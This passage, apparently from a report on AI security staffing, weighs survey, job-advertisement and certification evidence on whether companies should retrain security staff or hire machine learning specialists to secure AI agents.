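ISC2 reused the same data in a 2026 analysis of hiring, so the two publications are not separate evidence. Among respondents with a skills need, 30% said their organisation could not find people with the right skills, and 15% said AI had made it unclear which skills they would need. ISC2 warns managers against looking for "unicorns", people who have mastered security fundamentals and can also train and interpret advanced AI systems. The few who exist often leave for better-paid work on AI products.

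*The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (SANS Institute, 2026) reports a survey of 947 people by the SANS Institute, which sells security training, and GIAC, its certification body. In the survey, 60% said that not having the right staff was a bigger problem than not having enough, and 40% said the opposite. A year earlier the gap was only four percentage points. Respondents had to choose one, so some of the 60% may also be short of people. Most respondents were security leaders, more than half were in North America, and 16% worked in human resources and may know little about what the security team can do.

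Both organisations sell the courses and certificates that their surveys recommend. Training would help if employers lack skills, whereas a shortage of people would call for higher salaries. ISC2 has stopped publishing its estimate of how many more security workers the world needs, saying that respondents now care more about skills. The two organisations may still be right that the problem is skills, since the seven tasks suggest that many companies have suitable staff who have not yet learned about agents.

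One finding in the SANS survey is clearly about securing AI, or at least governing it. The survey found that 54% of organisations have AI governance policies, while 38% give staff comprehensive AI security training. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as "comprehensive", so the 38% may include organisations whose training is a yearly slide presentation.

Two other surveys also leave it unclear what skills organisations need to secure AI. In June 2026, ISC2 (2026) reported that 47% of security leaders called AI the most pressing skill for their training programmes. In a July survey of 856 professionals who use AI at work, 62% did not think AI had reduced the need for foundational security skills, while 26% thought it had (ISC2, 2026). Those respondents were describing how AI tools affect their own jobs. Foundational skills probably matter at least as much for securing agents, but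 the survey didn't cover that.

### What practitioners knew about attacks on models

Before companies used AI agents, researchers found that neither machine learning nor security staff were well prepared to defend models. Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations in 2020 and found that most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine learning systems. Boenisch and colleagues (2021) studied 72 practitioners and found that they had low awareness of security and privacy threats because their teams put making the product work first. Bieringer and colleagues found that practitioners at small companies often could not clearly distinguish attacks on models from other security threats.

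These studies are useful mainly as history. The practitioners in them built models themselves, while many who deploy models today have never trained one. The studies also dealt mostly with adversarial examples and data poisoning.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that a background in security was associated with greater concern about adversarial machine learning attacks, while a background in machine learning was not. If that held generally, it would be a reason to start with security staff, since a machine learning engineer who doesn't worry about attackers may not look for them.

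But only 12 professionals took part, and ten of them had worked in machine learning, so the comparison group without that experience was two people. The two measures of security background had p-values of 0.017 and 0.035, and the two measures of machine learning background had p-values of 0.056 and 0.101. (A p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if there is really none.) The difference between 0.035 and 0.056 is far too small to support a contrast between professions. The researchers also ran six tests of this kind. Under the simplest correction for multiple tests, a p-value has to be below about 0.008 to count as significant. Neither security result meets that threshold, and only one of the privacy results does, at 0.001.

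Some of the paper's evidence is also older than its publication date suggests, because the researchers recruited some participants at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, before most companies had used an agent. People can also worry about an attack without knowing how to stop it.

The second half of the study may be more useful in practice. Kakkad and colleagues built two capture-the-flag challenges, exercises where participants break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Both involved poisoning a model's training data. Students at Carnegie Mellon University found them engaging, but the study did not test whether they could later defend a system. A company could build a similar exercise around its own email assistant by hiding a made-up secret in a test mailbox.

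### What job advertisements ask for

Job advertisements show what employers say they want. The AI Workforce Consortium, which Cisco founded with Google, IBM, Microsoft and others, analysed security vacancies in the G7 countries. Coker (2026), in *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double*, reports that 28.5% of these vacancies required AI skills between October 2025 and March 2026, up from 14.2% a year earlier.

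Like the surveys, this analysis counts using AI and securing it together. The consortium, several of whose members sell AI tools, says skills with agents are becoming a standard requirement for security engineers, cloud security staff and people who detect and respond to attacks. It also describes AI taking over alert sorting while analysts check the results, so many of these job advertisements are probably for people who can work with AI tools.

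Rob T. Lee, the chief AI officer at SANS, found more than 2,500 vacancies for AI or machine learning security engineers on job platforms in March 2026. In the SANS Institute survey, 34% of the organisations that were adding roles had hired AI or machine learning security specialists, and 32% had added AI security engineers. Both shares are smaller among all organisations, since many were not adding roles. The two titles may describe the same job or quite different ones. An "AI security engineer" at a frontier developer might train models to resist attack, while one at an insurer might manage agents' accounts.

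Employers seem to be adding AI to existing privacy jobs much more often than creating separate ones. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026) examined 1,143 US vacancies for privacy staff and found that 51% used AI-related language, but only 68 job titles, about 6%, mentioned AI. The researchers caution that their sample was not designed to detect a new occupation growing elsewhere. Security could develop differently, but the pattern in privacy fits what the seven tasks suggest.

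*What Skills Do Cyber Security Professionals Need?* (2025), an earlier analysis of job advertisements, suggests that employers shouldn't expect one person to cover all seven. The skills advertised varied by role, and communication was the only one common to every role. Application security, for example, was among the top technical skills for testers but not for architects or managers. Companies already divide ordinary security among several kinds of specialist, and securing agents takes most of them.

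A researcher could find out what employers want by sorting the duties listed in a few hundred of these advertisements into the seven tasks. If most of the duties involved permissions, logging and testing, the new titles would largely be names for retrained security staff. A large share devoted to training models would suggest demand for machine learning specialists, and separating AI developers' advertisements from those of their customers would show whether that demand exists outside the laboratories.

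### An added skill or a separate profession

The US government's NICE Framework is a catalogue of security jobs and the skills they require. According to the SANS survey, 56% of organisations use it or its European equivalent to define roles, so its wording can end up in job descriptions. Its earlier definition of the "AI security" competency, reproduced by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers securing AI against attack, containing it where people use it, and countering malicious AI. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (December 2025) replaced this with the ability to understand AI systems and use them securely.

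The new definition would suit a course for all staff. It is less helpful to a company hiring someone to contain an agent, because containment is no longer in the description. The competency now includes 70 statements of knowledge and 20 of skill, and an employer could search these for the relevant ones. The proportions suggest more emphasis on knowing about AI security than on being able to do it.

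NICE also treats AI security as a competency that people in many jobs can have, rather than a separate job. The April 2026 update in NIST's *NICE Framework Change Logs* added a role for managing supply chain risk but none for AI security. NIST earlier described the competency as foundational knowledge of the overlap between AI and cybersecurity.

Certification bodies are moving towards separate credentials, though mostly for people already in security.

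| Credential | Intended for | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISACA's AAISM | Holders of two established security qualifications, CISM and CISSP | Governance, risk, and AI technologies and controls |
| CompTIA's SecAI+ | Security engineers, analysts and operations staff with three to four years' experience | Securing AI, using AI in security work, and compliance |
| ISC2's planned certification | Probably people with some security experience, and possibly AI professionals | Securing AI systems and managing AI threats and risks; details undecided in July 2026 |

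ISACA's *CISMs and CISSPs can now pursue the Advanced in AI Security Management* introduces a certification whose subjects are listed in another ISACA announcement. It seems best suited to managers. IT Brief New Zealand's *CompTIA launches SecAI+ to tackle AI security skills* (2026) describes SecAI+, which combines securing AI with using it. According to ADMIN Magazine's *New CompTIA Certification Focuses on AI Security* (2026), CompTIA designed SecAI+ to build on existing skills.

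ISC2 first added questions about AI to all nine of its certifications, then decided that the subject was distinct enough for a separate certification. Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* (2026) reports that members and employers kept asking for one, and that ISC2 hopes to start trial exams in early 2027. Demand for a certificate is weak evidence of a separate profession, since a certificate also helps people get hired and earns money for its issuer. Poireault's *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (2026) reports that ISC2 set up a coalition in October to map out careers in AI security, so the people who would define these jobs evidently consider them unsettled.

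An employer should therefore treat a certificate as a sign that someone has studied the subject. Certificates are the most common way of checking skills in the SANS survey, at 64%, while 49% of organisations test candidates when hiring. Employers would learn more from a practical test, such as giving a candidate an hour with a copy of the email assistant and its permissions, then asking how an outsider might steal a file and which change would stop it.

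### Retraining or hiring

For most companies, retraining security staff makes more sense than hiring AI researchers, because security staff can learn six of the seven tasks and only organisations that train models have much use for the seventh. Many also have relevant experience. In ISC2's 2025 study, 56% of respondents had come into security from IT, where they would have dealt with accounts, permissions and networks. Existing staff know which systems the company has and who will object when they restrict one. An AI researcher would have to learn all that, and would be expensive to hire and hard to keep. In the ISC2 study, 23% of respondents said their team already struggles to keep people whose skills are in demand.

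ISC2's advice to develop existing staff suits an organisation that sells certificates, but its reasoning about unicorns doesn't depend on that.

The main weakness of retraining is that it may never happen. A company that relies on its engineers to learn the subject instead of hiring a specialist, but gives them no time to learn it, will still lack the expertise. In the SANS survey, 60% named lack of time due to workload as the greatest barrier to training. ISC2 found that only 28% of respondents' organisations address skills shortages by letting staff do professional development during working hours.

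Companies also need people they can retrain. The consortium found that vacancies for senior security staff grew by 65% between October 2025 and March 2026, while junior vacancies grew by 5.9%. In *Hiring for the AI Era* (Coker, 2026), Kam Karaji, a security director at the NFL, worries that AI is taking over the routine work that teaches beginners how systems behave. Someone who has never read logs by hand may struggle to notice when an agent's log looks wrong.

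A machine learning specialist is worth hiring in two situations. One is when the company can change a model and has reason to, for instance because the model trains on records that outsiders can influence. The other is when the company cannot narrow an agent's permissions, as with the research agent, and must judge how far to trust a low attack success rate. Misjudging it could cost more than the specialist's salary. The specialist would still need a security engineer to set whatever limits are possible.

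### Where the specialist sits

Ajay Hayre, a recruiter at Robert Walters, told Coker that some businesses are hiring for AI-specific roles inside their security teams. These specialists work close to the people who handle incidents, but product teams may not consult them until an agent is nearly finished. Zhang and colleagues' SecMLOps engineer works alongside the model builders instead. The engineer can object to a risky source of training data before anyone uses it, but may find it awkward to delay a colleague's launch.

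Many of the largest companies have made an existing leader the part-time head of AI security. This is cheap and gives staff someone to ask, but it works only if that leader has time for the role and someone below them can do the technical work.

Smaller companies can bring in outside expertise. In ISC2's 2025 study, 20% of respondents said their organisation outsourced work to make up for skills shortages, 19% used outside service providers and 17% hired temporary contractors. These figures cover all security skills. For AI, a contractor could reasonably run a red team once a year or design the tests that staff repeat after each model update. Outsourcing decisions about permissions would be riskier, because an outsider may not know, for example, that a salesperson is helping with an acquisition. Jon Brandt of ISACA suggests adding staff, even temporarily, to fill gaps in documentation and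 data governance, which would help the company find out what its agents can access.

None of these surveys compares how secure the resulting systems are. An experiment could give the same agent, with a dozen planted flaws, to security teams with and without a machine learning specialist, and to specialists working alone. The number and type of flaws each group found would be better evidence of what expertise organisations need than job titles are. The security teams would presumably find more of the permission flaws, and the specialists would be more likely to detect a poisoned training set.

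Another 22% of ISC2's respondents said their organisation cross-trained employees from outside the security team. Cross-training may be the most useful option for a company that buys its assistants. The administrator who approved the sales team's request worked in IT, and the security team's specialists would not have seen the request until four months later.
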